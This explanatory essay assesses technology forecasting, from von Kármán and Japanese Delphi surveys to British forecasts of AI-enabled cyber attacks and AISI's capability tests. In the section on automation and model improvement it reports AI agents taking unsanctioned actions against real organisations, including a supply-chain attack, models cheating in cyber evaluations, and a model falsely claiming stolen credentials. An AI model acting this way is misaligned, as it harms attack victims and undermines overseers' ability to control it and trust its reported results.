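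Historians disagree about how well von Kármán forecast the intercontinental ballistic missile, which became the most important weapon of the period. Vannevar Bush, who had run US military research during the war, told a Senate committee in December 1945 that a rocket with a range of 3,000 miles would be impossible for many years. Gorn credits von Kármán with persuading Air Force planners to reject that view. But Spires, in *Beyond Horizons*, says von Kármán's study mentioned such missiles only in passing, because the group expected technical barriers to delay them for at least a decade. Von Kármán recommended starting with jet-powered missiles that stayed within the atmosphere. The Air Force followed this advice, and Spires thinks doing so delayed the American ballistic missile.

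The Soviet Union successfully tested an intercontinental missile in 1957, 12 years after the report. The forecast of "at least a decade" would therefore count as correct, even though the accompanying advice helped to slow the United States down.

Von Kármán's successes are also hard to interpret because he was advising the organisation that would pay for the inventions. He recommended that the Air Forces spend between a quarter and a third of their peacetime budget on research. The new Air Force built some of the research centres he wanted, which helped make his forecasts come true.

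Japan has the longest systematic record of long-range technology forecasts. Since about 1970, its government has asked experts roughly every five years which scientific and technical developments to expect over the next 30 years. The experts mostly estimate when each development will happen. The surveys use the Delphi method, which Kerstin Cuhls, a German specialist in Japanese forecasting, describes as a survey in at least two rounds. From the second round on, the experts see the earlier answers and can revise their own.

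The first survey covered 644 topics. Two decades later, Japan's National Institute of Science and Technology Policy, NISTEP, checked 530 of them and found that 64 per cent had come about fully or partly. The Institute for Future Engineering (未来工学研究所), in *Study about the realization rate of the Delphi survey* (2011), compared the first five surveys, each about 20 years after the experts had answered:

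| Survey | Fully realised | Partly realised | Not realised |
|---|---|---|---|
| First (1970) | 28% | 36% | 36% |
| Second | 21% | 63% | 16% |
| Third | 20% | 51% | 29% |
| Fourth | 16% | 55% | 29% |
| Fifth (1991) | 10% | 58% | 32% |

The usually quoted success rate of about 70 per cent includes both full and partial success, and most of it is partial. The share of topics that came about in full fell with every survey. The decline may not mean that the experts became worse at forecasting. NISTEP notes that the later surveys contained more topics and gradually took in fundamental science, which is probably harder to forecast than products. Some topics were also not yet due after 20 years. Experts in the fifth survey, for example, expected a permanently staffed base on the Moon in the 2010s, which did not happen.

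The institute has since tried to make the scoring less subjective. For its *Survey on the status of realization of future science and technology* (2023), which re-examined the surveys of the 1990s, staff looked for published evidence that a development had happened. When they could not judge a topic objectively, they sent experts a questionnaire about it.

### Computers are easier to forecast than lasers

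In 1967 Herman Kahn, a nuclear strategist who became the best-known futurist of his time, and Anthony Wiener published *The Year 2000*, which listed 100 technical innovations they considered very likely by the end of the century. The researcher Richard Albright later asked eight experts to rate each one on a five-point scale, from "Bingo" (a remarkable prediction that had come true) to "What?" (as in "What were they thinking?"). A forecast passed if its average rating was at least "Okay".

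*Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from "The Year 2000"* (Muehlhauser 2016) reports that about 45 per cent of the forecasts were judged correct. About 80 per cent of those on computers and communications were right, compared with less than half of those in other fields. The best-rated forecasts included cheap worldwide communication and the pervasive use of computers in business. Among the worst were human hibernation and the use of nuclear explosives for mining.

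Kott and Perconti found a similar difference among their military forecasts. Forecasts about sensors, cyber warfare, electronic warfare and command systems averaged 0.87, while those about weapons, vehicles and protection averaged 0.65. Forecasts about weapons that strike a target in direct view, including lasers and electromagnetic guns, scored lowest, at 0.50.

Albright's explanation is that computers and communications equipment had already been improving and getting cheaper for years by 1967, so forecasters could extend the trend. In *The Future of War Technology Whispers to Us From the Past*, Kott (2019) thinks the same method could work for weapons. For systems from medieval archers to modern tanks, he calculated how much energy each could direct at a target per second, relative to the weight of the whole system. The figure doubled about every 60 years until the 1830s and about every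 15 years afterwards.

Kott argues that inventions do not necessarily break such a trend. Each technology eventually reaches its limits, and a new one takes over and continues the trend. But Kott fitted his curve to weapons that already existed, and the curve bends sharply in the 1830s. A forecaster in 1820 who extended the old line would have badly underestimated what followed.

The US armed forces have often expected too much from new weapons. *On Optimism About New Military Technologies* (Lin 2026, Texas National Security Review) collects examples. In 1966 the Secretary of the Army told Congress that "all major engineering problems have been solved" for a system to shoot down ballistic missiles. The United States opened one site in 1975 and shut it within months because of its cost and doubts about whether it could stop a large attack. The Navy spent about $500 million over 15 years on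 a gun that used electricity to fire projectiles. Officials called the gun revolutionary, but the Navy cancelled it in 2021 because the barrel wore out too quickly and ships could not supply enough power.

Herbert Lin blames several influences for overly optimistic forecasts of military technology. People tend to underestimate how long their own projects will take, and American military culture admires a "can-do" attitude. The services also compete for money, which gives programme managers a reason to exaggerate. Even when a weapon works, planners may forget that an enemy will respond. In the early 1970s the United States began putting several warheads on each missile, expecting to keep this advantage for a generation. The Soviet Union soon did the same with larger missiles that could carry more warheads.

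Lin thinks people also underestimate the effects of technology over longer periods. In 1977, government auditors criticised the plan for the GPS satellite navigation system because its future users had not formally established that they needed it. The US military now worries that it depends on GPS too much. Lin cites Amara's Law, a saying that people overestimate a technology's effect in the short run and underestimate it in the long run.

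Lin chose his cases to illustrate over-optimism, so they cannot show how common it is. In their larger collection, Fye and colleagues found that forecasters were as likely to expect a development too late as too early. Both findings could be true if optimism is strongest among people asking for money to build something. The Army study's low score for lasers and electromagnetic guns also suggests that Lin's examples are not isolated cases. A forecast from a programme's own managers therefore deserves less trust from a government than the same forecast from somebody with nothing to gain.

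### What a hit rate leaves out

A success rate of 76 per cent may not show skill, partly because vague forecasts are easy to fulfil. RAND's *How Accurate Were Predictions for the Future?* reviews forecasts that the research institute gathered from experts in 1964, and counts among the successes that robotics has eliminated some jobs. It is hard to see how that forecast could have failed. Albright's judges disagreed most about ambiguous items, such as "new techniques for keeping physically fit". Kott and Perconti dropped the vaguest statements from their list, but their judges still had to guess what some of the others meant.

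Many forecasts also describe things that were already happening. One of the 81 military statements, from about 1999, is that computers will be widely used on the battlefield. Another is that tanks will be no lighter than in the 1990s. Neither took much foresight. The list also includes conflicting predictions because it combines several authors' forecasts. One author expected an electromagnetic gun on an aircraft and another expected no such guns on aircraft or ground vehicles, so the list was likely to contain a correct prediction either way.

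Suppose a magazine editor in 1996 copies 100 products from arms makers' brochures, with no idea which will succeed, and predicts that all of them will exist by 2020. Most already have prototypes, and 76 exist by then. An expert makes 100 separate forecasts, and 76 of those also come true. The expert's hit rate is 76 per cent, but this is no better than the editor's. One common measure of skill divides the improvement over a simple method by the largest improvement possible, which here gives (76 − 76) / (100 − 76), or zero.

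If the editor had scored only 40, the expert's skill would be (76 − 40) / (100 − 40), or 0.6, which is very good. So the same hit rate can reflect a lot of skill or none. Kott and Perconti had no such baseline, and neither did Albright, as Muehlhauser points out, so we cannot tell from their results how much more the forecasters knew than an ordinary reader of the trade press.

A study of mental health care, which Kott and Perconti cite, was better designed in one respect. In 1981 its researchers wrote 18 scenarios and predicted that nine would happen and nine would not. Thirty years later, 13 of the 18 predictions (72 per cent) were right. Guessing by coin toss would get nine right on average, and 13 or more about one time in 20. The result is some evidence of skill, though from only 18 predictions.

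A hit rate also ignores technologies that nobody predicted. The 1937 report could have been right about all 13 of its inventions and still have missed the atomic bomb. Suppose that 62 of 81 forecasts come true, about 76 per cent, but that 38 other important technologies appear that were not on the list. The forecasters then foresaw only 62 of the 100 technologies that mattered. Kott and Perconti call this perhaps the most profound limitation of their study, and accept that missing a technology is as serious as predicting one that never comes. For a government worried about surprise attacks, missing one is probably worse, because a false alarm wastes money while an unforeseen weapon may kill people.

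### Scoring probabilities

Forecasters can avoid some of these problems by answering precise questions with probabilities. The standard measure of accuracy for such answers is the Brier score. For a yes-or-no question, it is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A forecast of 80 per cent scores (0.8 − 1)², or 0.04, if the event happens and (0.8 − 0)², or 0.64, if it does not. Lower scores are better, and always answering 50 per cent gives a score of 0.25.

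Overconfidence makes the score much worse. Kahn and Wiener wrote that they would probably agree with 90 to 95 per cent of the estimates on their list. If they had given each of the 100 innovations a 90 per cent chance, and 45 had happened, their average score would have been about 0.45, much worse than if they had answered 50 per cent every time. Muehlhauser thinks they really were this overconfident, though he notes that they also denied trying to predict any particular aspect of the future.

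The same calculation works for a list with a 76 per cent hit rate. A forecaster who was certain of every item would score 0.24, because each of the 24 failures in 100 adds a full point to the total before averaging. A forecaster who could not tell which items would come true, but knew that about three-quarters of such forecasts do, could answer 76 per cent each time and score 0.18. It would be unfair to score the military writers of the 1990s as if they had been certain, because some of them discussed their doubts at length. Kott and Perconti recorded even a cautious "it is possible" as a plain prediction, so nobody can now work out how well those writers judged their own uncertainty.

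The largest test of probability forecasts by a government ran from 2011 to 2015. IARPA, which funds research for the US intelligence agencies, had teams of university researchers compete to predict world events. Over four years it asked about 500 questions, such as whether a country would leave the eurozone by a certain date. The winning team, the Good Judgment Project, recruited thousands of volunteers and assigned them at random to different ways of working, so that it could see which of these improved their scores. (The tournament's version of the Brier score also counted the "no" side of each question, which doubles the numbers above.)

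*Developing Expert Political Judgment* (Chang et al., 2016) reports that less than an hour of training improved forecasters' Brier scores by 6 to 11 per cent in each of the project's four years. The training taught people, among other things, to start with how often similar events had happened. Working in teams helped more. *Superforecasting* (Tetlock and Gardner, 2015) reports that teams were 23 per cent more accurate than individuals in the first year. The project then put the best 2 per cent of its forecasters into teams of their own, and they kept their lead in later years. This is good evidence that a government can improve its forecasts cheaply, at least on questions with a clear answer within about a year.

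Accuracy fell as people looked further ahead. The best forecasters were more accurate at 300 days than ordinary volunteers were at 100, but hardly any questions ran much longer than a year. Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who helped lead the project, had earlier found that political experts' forecasts were little better than chance when they looked three to five years ahead.

*Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (Tetlock et al., 2023) examines forecasts that experts made in 1988 and 1997 for the next 5, 10 and 25 years. The forecasts covered two topics chosen because they change slowly, which countries would acquire nuclear weapons and which borders would move. Specialists on nuclear proliferation predicted its spread better than experts from other fields did, but specialists on borders had no such advantage. Accuracy also fell faster with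 time on topics where expertise did not help.

Long-range forecasting is possible on some subjects. Comparing specialists with other experts is a fairer test than a hit rate, because on slow-changing subjects anybody can be right most of the time by predicting no change. Specialists can watch for signs of a nuclear weapon being built, because the work takes years and requires large factories and scarce materials. New uses of software leave far fewer traces, and no tournament has yet tested forecasts of them over 25 years.

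## Did governments see AI-enabled cyber attacks coming?

British officials were mostly right about the direction in which AI would change cyber attacks, but they underestimated how fast AI models would improve. Their forecasts can be checked without waiting decades because the government has published them since January 2024, attached probabilities to many of them and looked only two or three years ahead.

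### What Britain's cyber agency forecast

The forecasts come from the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the intelligence agency GCHQ. *The near-term impact of AI on the cyber threat* came out in January 2024 and covered the following two years. *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027* followed in May 2025, and *Artificial intelligence and cyber intrusion*, which looks ahead to 2028, came out in autumn 2026. NCSC analysts use classified intelligence as well as academic work and information from companies, so their record is a fair test of what a well-informed government can foresee.

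When these analysts write "likely" or "unlikely", they mean a particular range. They follow a scale that all British intelligence analysts share:

| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Remote chance | Up to 5% |
| Highly unlikely | 10–20% |
| Unlikely | 25–35% |
| Realistic possibility | 40% to just under 50% |
| Likely or probable | 55–75% |
| Highly likely | 80–90% |
| Almost certain | 95% or more |

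The ranges leave gaps, so an analyst who puts the chance at 78 per cent has to round it up or down. But the ranges make it possible to check the forecasts.

Nine of the 14 key judgements in the NCSC's first two assessments contain the words "almost certainly", the top of the likelihood scale. An agency can safely be that sure so often only if it forecasts things that are hard to get wrong, such as that AI will lead to more attacks. The NCSC wrote that attackers of every kind were already using AI to some degree by January 2024, so this forecast required little more than assuming that they would continue.

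The table below includes some of the riskier judgements. The last row comes from the NCSC's annual review of November 2026.

| Date | Judgement | Stated likelihood | Result by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2024 | AI will make attacks more numerous and more damaging within two years | Almost certain | Probably right, but AI's share is unknown |
| January 2024 | Sophisticated uses will be limited to attackers with good training data, expertise and money | Highly likely | Partly right |
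| May 2025 | AI will improve existing methods rather than create new ones | Highly likely | Right so far |
| May 2025 | The most significant development will be AI that helps find and exploit software flaws | Highly likely | Right so far |
| May 2025 | More states and criminals will get AI-enabled hacking tools | Highly likely | Right |
| May 2025 | Somebody will develop fully automated, end-to-end advanced attacks by 2027 | Unlikely | Open to dispute |
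| May 2025 | There will be technical surprises | Likely | Right |
| November 2026 | Criminals will use AI-powered malware against critical infrastructure by 2028 | Highly likely | Not yet due |

In 2024 the NCSC also divided attackers into three groups and rated how much AI would help each group with five kinds of task. It expected the biggest improvement in phishing and similar tricks to obtain passwords, especially for unskilled hackers, who started from a low base. It rated AI's help in moving from one computer to others inside a network as "minimal" for states and organised criminals, and "no uplift" for the unskilled.

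The NCSC thought attackers would need high-quality data to train AI for advanced cyber attacks. It thought a few highly capable states might have enough malware to train a model, but that AI would give other attackers only modest help.

These forecasts also assumed no significant breakthrough in "transformative AI", which the NCSC defined as an advanced system with a transformative impact on society. The NCSC warned that such a breakthrough could greatly affect malware and zero-day exploits. Popper would have accepted a conditional forecast like this. But the assumption comes after the list of key judgements, where a minister might miss it, and it is hard to say whether it held. Reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before they answer, appeared in late 2024 and made AI much better at hacking, but few people would have called the first ones transformative in the NCSC's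 sense.

In May 2025 the NCSC left the assumption out and wrote that "technical surprise is likely", which means a 55 to 75 per cent chance on its scale. The NCSC was now franker about how little anyone could know, but its warning gave a hospital no guidance on what to prepare for.

### What attackers did with AI

A serious test came four months later, in September 2025, when Anthropic, the US company that develops the Claude models, detected a spying campaign that it attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. It described the campaign that November in *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*. The group had used Claude against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies, and had broken into a small number of them. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80 to 90 per cent of the work, with people stepping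 in at four to six important decisions in each operation. Some security researchers complained that the company had published too little technical evidence for others to check its account.

If Anthropic was right, the NCSC had correctly predicted what kind of attacker would make advanced use of AI, but had misjudged how. The group misused a commercial model rather than training one on its own malware, and relied mostly on hacking tools that anyone can download. Claude also helped it move around inside victims' networks, the task for which the NCSC had expected "minimal" gains even among the most capable states. All this happened within the two years the January 2024 assessment covered.

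The theory about training data looked even weaker the following spring. *Beyond Autonomous Attacks*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that in April 2026 Anthropic announced that its general-purpose model Claude Mythos had found and exploited zero-day vulnerabilities in every major operating system and web browser. The NCSC had been right in 2025 to single out the search for software flaws as the most important development. But it had expected AI to help with zero-days mainly when used by skilled groups that adapted models for the purpose or built their own.

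Attackers' methods changed much less than the AI models did. On 30 November 2026 CISA, the US agency for cyber defence, warned about "agentic offensive frameworks", software that uses AI models to automate stages of an attack. MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, reports that CISA had responded to many incidents at all levels of government and in critical infrastructure, though it gave no figure. CISA found that attackers were using the same techniques on the same kinds of flaw as before, but faster, against more organisations and by more routes.

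The NCSC had reached a similar view in its annual review earlier that month. It had not seen AI make a new class of attack possible in the real world, according to *AI didn't create the weaknesses, it's revealed them*, a summary by techUK, the British technology industry's trade association. Richard Horne, the NCSC's chief executive, said the danger came from old vulnerabilities that attackers could now find and exploit on a much larger scale.

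This is the best result in the NCSC's record, because the forecast could have been wrong. The NCSC was in effect assessing its own forecast, and "a new class of attack" is vague enough that a campaign in which software does most of the hacking could arguably count as one. But CISA's experience in the United States also supports the forecast.

The forecast of more numerous and more damaging attacks is hard to assess. In its annual review for 2025, the NCSC counted 204 nationally significant incidents, up from 89 the year before, while the total number of incidents it handled hardly changed. Attackers may have done more damage because of AI or for other reasons, and the counts alone don't show which.

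It is too early to judge the forecasts for 2028. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Chief Warns of AI Ransomware Threat to UK Critical Infrastructure* reports that the NCSC thinks it "highly likely" that criminals will use AI-powered malware against power stations, airports and hospitals by then. RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure* includes the NCSC's June 2026 judgement that attackers would likely be using AI by 2028 to exploit known flaws in old technology at scale. CISA described something close to this only five months later.

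### Was full automation "unlikely"?

The NCSC's riskiest forecast was that the development of fully automated, end-to-end advanced attacks was "unlikely to 2027". On the official scale, "unlikely" means a 25 to 35 per cent chance. But the assessment's next sentence, "Skilled cyber actors will need to remain in the loop", includes no probability. Readers could therefore have concluded either that the risk was nearly one in three or that such attacks would not be developed by then.

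Anthropic's case only just fits the forecast. People still made the main decisions, and Claude sometimes claimed to have obtained passwords that did not work or secrets that were already public. Anthropic considered these false claims an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

The forecast looked less reliable a year later, after Google found that attackers had automated both the discovery and the use of flaws. Those are important stages of an attack, but an "end-to-end" attack presumably also includes choosing the victim, getting through its network and taking something of value.

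AI agents have also attacked real targets without a hacker directing them. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, disclosed in 2026 that agents in a routine cyber test had taken "sustained, unsanctioned action directed at real people and organisations". AISI later examined why Anthropic's Mythos 5, a model it had tested, had pursued an unsanctioned supply-chain attack (an attack on a target through the software or suppliers it relies on). On a strict reading, the NCSC's forecast may already have failed, because no skilled criminal was involved.

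The first two assessments discuss states, criminals and activists who use AI, but do not mention AI that attacks without instruction. A hit rate does not capture omissions like this one or the 1937 committee's failure to foresee the atomic bomb.

Suppose the NCSC meant 30 per cent. Its Brier score on this question will be (0.3 − 1)², or 0.49, if fully automated attacks arrive within the forecast period, and (0.3 − 0)², or 0.09, if they do not. A single score of 0.49 would not prove that the NCSC judged badly. The unhedged statement about skilled people would score 1 if it turned out to be wrong.

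The analysts could have avoided most of this argument by defining "fully automated" and "advanced", and saying whether "to 2027" includes 2027.

### How fast the models improved

AISI's figures for what AI models can do went out of date much faster than the NCSC's forecasts of what attackers will do.

Its main measure is the time horizon, the length of task that a model completes at a stated success rate. A task's length is the time a human expert would need, and the model itself may be quicker or slower. AISI has a set of self-contained exercises in finding and exploiting weaknesses. It timed experts on over a third of the exercises and relied on expert estimates for the others. It then runs a model on all the exercises and calculates the length at which the model succeeds 80 per cent of the time. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026) reports a time horizon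 of 16 minutes for Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model from September 2025.

In November 2025 AISI estimated that the time horizon of the best models was doubling every eight months. The government published the figure the next month in a Department for Science, Innovation and Technology announcement, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. In February 2026 AISI cut its estimate of the doubling time to 4.7 months, counting from the arrival of reasoning models in late 2024.

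If the time horizon doubles every *d* months, then over *t* months it grows by a factor of

2^(*t*/*d*).

If the length of the tasks that models can complete doubles every eight months, it grows by a factor of about 2.8 in a year (2^(12/8)), compared with about 5.9 if it doubles every 4.7 months (2^(12/4.7)). Starting from 16-minute tasks, models would manage 45-minute tasks after a year at the slower rate and 94-minute tasks at the faster one. After two years, the factors would be 8 and about 34, so models would manage tasks of roughly two hours at the slower rate and nine hours at the faster one.

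People planning a defence may care more about how much time is left. Going from 16 minutes to eight hours, a full working day, takes about 4.9 doublings. That is 39 months at the older rate and 23 months at the newer one, so the revision shortened the time to prepare by 16 months.

AISI's next results, for Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, were far above both trends. Less than eight months after Sonnet 4.5 came out, Mythos Preview succeeded on every attempt at the six exercises that would take an expert eight hours or more. Six exercises are too few to establish a time horizon of eight hours, but a doubling time of 4.7 months would have raised Sonnet's time horizon from 16 minutes to less than an hour by then.

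AISI had warned that its curve was an imperfect model, not a prediction. The curve is based on a small number of AI models, although the February estimate stays between 4.1 and 5.0 months whichever one is left out. AISI also limits each attempt to 2.5 million tokens, the small chunks of text that a model reads and writes. This keeps the results comparable over time but understates what the newest models can do. Without the limit, they succeed so often that AISI cannot calculate a time horizon.

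Some scores may instead be too high, since AISI reported in July 2026 that it had found models cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. Still, the research non-profit METR measured a related skill, software engineering, and its results imply a doubling time of 4.2 months over the same period. The exact doubling time is uncertain, but eight months was clearly too long.

The new estimate reached companies fairly quickly. In April 2026 ministers sent business leaders an open letter about AI and cyber attacks. techUK's *Government issues open letter to business leaders outlining AI cyber threats* told members that, according to AISI, "frontier model capabilities" were doubling every four months, down from eight. AISI's own estimate was narrower and concerned only the length of certain hacking exercises.

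### The test that should have outlasted 2026

AISI also tests models on cyber ranges, because success at separate exercises does not show that a model can carry out a long attack. Its first two ranges represented small networks without active defenders, and the models started with access to them. One, "The Last Ones", requires 32 steps. No publicly released model had completed it before April 2026. By May, Mythos Preview had solved it in six of ten attempts and the other range, "Cooling Tower", in three of ten.

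AISI needed a harder range and spent five months building one, called Zero Energy. It simulates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. The US security company SpecterOps helped build it, and the NCSC helped review its security design. Zero Energy had much stronger protection than the earlier ranges, and its designers did not build in a route to the goal. AISI predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

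On 1 December 2026 AISI announced that two had. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* gives the typical times and costs:

| Model | Runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

An infrastructure fault stopped GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run. The five-hour figure in the headlines comes from GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run, which took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote, "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer."

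AISI saw the two Astra models form hypotheses, test them with experiments and build their own tools, which no model had done on its earlier ranges. According to Anews' *OpenAIs GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UKs toughest cyber test in just 5 hours* (2026), AISI agreed with OpenAI that both models had reached the company's "Critical" level of cyber capability, meaning they can develop and carry out new attack strategies against protected targets on their own.

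The test was easier than a real attack in several ways. AISI switched off the safeguards that OpenAI builds into the public versions. The simulated computers had automated protection, but there was no security team, human or AI, to notice the intruder and respond. AISI had turned off one set of Windows security features because it did not work well in the simulation, and the software lacked the latest patches. The models also had a single goal, to obtain one administrator account's credential.

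The network was also small and unusual. Unlike most organisations' networks, it had no real users, cloud services or ageing equipment. These differences could make a real network harder or easier to attack. Careless users and old machines, for example, give an intruder more openings. Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, said Zero Energy may be more secure than many real company networks, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*.

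A misconfiguration also gave the models more initial access to internal systems than AISI had intended, though no login credentials. In *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, Mathur quotes the researchers as saying that the models began from "a position of assumed compromise", as if an intruder had already got past the outer defences. AISI will correct the misconfiguration in future versions.

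The mistake makes AISI's forecast harder to score, because the test the models took was easier than the one AISI had predicted they would fail. Nobody knows whether the Astra models would have solved the version of Zero Energy that its designers intended. But the error is unlikely to explain the difference between generations, since GPT-5.6 Sol presumably had the same advantage and failed every time.

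Evidence from outside government also suggests the improvement was real. In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, Irregular, a company that tests AI models' hacking skills, used current off-the-shelf software and hardware with no planted flaws. GPT-6 Astra succeeded at 63 per cent of the easy challenges, compared with 14 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. The success rate on medium challenges rose less, from 15 to 30 per cent.

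Haigh cautioned that the Zero Energy result did not prove that AI can reliably break into any well-protected organisation or evade a capable security team. But he thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could get into some British company networks on their own.

AISI might have been more cautious about its prediction if it had applied its own trend, in which the best models' time horizon doubles every 4.7 months. The range took five months to build, so the time horizon would more than double before it was finished. *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy”*, an article on the Romanian news site CursDeGuvernare, reports that AISI kept raising its forecasts during 2026 but that progress outran even the revised ones. The trend, like Kott's curve of weapon power, was least reliable when it began to change.

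### Did forecasters outside government do better?

Most forecasters also underestimated AI. The writer Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of forecasts about AI in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026). The general public and superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments, underestimated it most. AI experts came closer but still underestimated it, while company leaders expected slightly too much.

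Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to be earning a combined $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, but by Todd's count the two companies passed that level by July. Todd was more bullish than most people but still underestimated AI progress in mathematics. He forecast that the best score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard problems, would reach 32 per cent by the end of 2026, but it was 94 per cent by September.

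Todd's scoring covers AI in general, so it cannot show how well anyone else would have forecast cyber attacks. It does suggest that AISI's error was not unique to governments. The tournament forecasters tend to start from past frequencies, which may make their forecasts less accurate when progress is speeding up.

The result for company leaders contrasts with Lin's history of military technology, in which the people asking for money promised too much. AI company leaders also have reasons to exaggerate, but they can see unreleased models, and over these 18 months that access may have helped their forecasts more than impartiality would have. A government that believed their forecasts would have been closer to the truth than one that dismissed them as salesmanship.

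The NCSC was right about the direction of the threat, so its basic advice to organisations from 2024 still holds, and Haigh acknowledged that none of his advice in December 2026 was new. Had the agency expected AI to invent new kinds of attack, it might have steered organisations towards exotic defences and away from patches and second identity checks. But it underestimated how quickly the threat would grow, so a company that decided in 2025 to replace its oldest systems by 2028 may have made the right decision but scheduled the work too late.

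Officials have begun to expect their own judgements to go out of date sooner. In June 2026 the cyber agencies of the US, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which form the Five Eyes intelligence alliance, wrote that assumptions about cyber risk can go out of date "in months, not years", according to CyberScoop's *five eyes alliance say advanced ai hacking models months away*. In December Haigh told organisations to treat any risk analysis from 2025 or earlier as probably outdated. That would include the NCSC's own assessment of May 2025, which was supposed to last until 2027.

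Haigh also expects open-weight models to match the Astra models' hacking ability during 2027, because AISI's work suggests that they trail the frontier by four to six months. GPT-6 Astra came out in September 2026 and GPT-6.2 Astra in November, so with the lag he cites, open-weight models would catch up in the first half of 2027.

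## Why do governments fail to act on warnings they already have?

Haigh forecasts that within a few months anyone may be able to download a model as good at hacking as the Astra models. Governments have often had warnings as clear as this and done little about them. Sometimes officials could not pick out the warning from everything else they were reading. At other times they understood it but put off deciding what to do, or argued over whose job it was.

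### Signals and noise

The historian Roberta Wohlstetter wrote the classic account of a missed warning, *Pearl Harbor: Warning and Decision* (1962), about Japan's surprise attack on the US fleet in Hawaii on 7 December 1941. She distinguished signals, information that points to a particular danger, from noise, the irrelevant or misleading information around them. As Zarate and Sokolski explain in *Nuclear Heuristics* (2009), she found that the United States had collected enough relevant information but failed to pick it out from the rest. Signals that later looked unmistakable were ambiguous at the time, and officials also had good evidence for the wrong interpretations.

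For example, US listening stations picked up no radio signals from the Japanese aircraft carriers after 26 November. Analysts reported more than once that they saw no sign of the fleet leaving home waters. They may have meant only that they did not know where the carriers were, but a commander could easily have found the reports reassuring.

Blum and Paté-Cornell (2018), in *Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises*, estimated how much the Japanese carriers' radio silence in 1941 revealed about their location. Drawing on what US officers believed at the time, they put the chance of hearing nothing at 80 per cent if the carriers were either in home waters or crossing the open Pacific. The chance was 20 per cent if they were around the Pacific islands that Japan governed, where US analysts expected a lot of radio traffic. The silence should therefore have made those islands a less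 likely location, but it could not by itself show whether the carriers were in home waters or on their way to Hawaii.

The economist Thomas Schelling's foreword to Wohlstetter's book, excerpted in SKMurphy's *Thomas Schelling on Strategic Surprise* (2018), lists causes of surprise that have little to do with noise. They include procrastination, internal disagreement and jobs that everyone assumes somebody else is doing. He adds that people hesitate to act until they are sure the moment has come, and by then it is usually too late.

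Officials may also dismiss a danger because it seems too extreme. Joel Brenner, a former head of US counterintelligence policy, recounts in *Myth of the AI Oracle* (2026) that senior American officers in 1941 refused to run a war game about an attack on Pearl Harbor because they thought such an attack too improbable. Michael Handel, the historian who wrote about chaff, described the resulting paradox, in which a very risky attack seems unlikely, so the victim does not prepare for it, which makes it less risky.

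### Are the leaders to blame?

In *Analysis, War, and Decision*, the political scientist Richard Betts (1978) argued that the major intelligence failures were due mainly to leaders' psychology, and much less to analysts missing relevant facts. Leaders often heard a correct estimate and dismissed it. Betts also thought that no reorganisation could prevent such failures entirely, because the evidence will always be ambiguous and reforms lose their force over time.

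The war of October 1973, in which Egypt and Syria surprised Israel, supports Betts's argument. Israelis later discussed six reforms, including a special intelligence adviser to the prime minister and a central unit to evaluate intelligence. Betts noted that the United States already had an equivalent of each, yet US intelligence had also failed to foresee the war.

A reform that fixes one failure can also cause another. In the Cyprus crisis of 1974, according to a Senate committee that Betts cites, American leaders paid too much attention to the latest raw reports and too little to finished analysis. In 1973, officials had made the opposite mistake, disregarding signs of war that contradicted the finished analysis. A rule about which kind of report to trust would have helped in one crisis and done harm in the other. Leaders also have little time to read intelligence. When Betts served briefly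 as a junior member of the National Security Council staff, even he could not read all the intelligence relevant to his work.

Some failures do begin with analysts or missing information. In 1962 the United States stopped flying spy planes over Cuba for 38 days. Without photographs, CIA analysts wrongly concluded that the Soviet Union had not put offensive missiles there. But Brenner explains that the flights had stopped because of a political disagreement about their dangers, so even this case fits Betts's view that intelligence failure and policy failure are hard to separate.

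Surprises have continued. The Modern War Institute's *Surprise, Surprise* mentions the Hamas attack on Israel in October 2023, 50 years after the Yom Kippur War. Israeli officials had obtained a Hamas plan for such an attack more than a year earlier but judged it beyond the group's abilities.

### What false alarms cost

Leaders have a reasonable excuse for ignoring some warnings, because most warnings of rare events are false. Suppose an agency looks into 1,010 suspicious events a year, 10 of which are the start of serious attacks. Its warning system detects nine of the attacks but raises an alarm for 5 per cent of the 1,000 harmless events. It therefore issues 59 warnings, of which 50 (85 per cent) are false.

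Suppose also that each warning costs $1 million, because organisations shut down computers and call in staff. An attack costs $20 million if it comes without warning and nothing if the organisations were ready. The yearly cost is then:

- without any warnings, 10 × $20 million = $200 million
- with warnings, (59 × $1 million) + (1 × $20 million) = $79 million.

The system saves $121 million a year even though most of its warnings are false. A warning is worth issuing if the probability of an attack is greater than the cost of the warning divided by the loss it would prevent. Here that threshold is 5 per cent, and about 15 per cent of the warnings are real.

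But people lose patience. If they respond to only one warning in three, they prevent three attacks and suffer seven. The cost rises to about $160 million, and two-thirds of the saving disappears even though the system is just as accurate.

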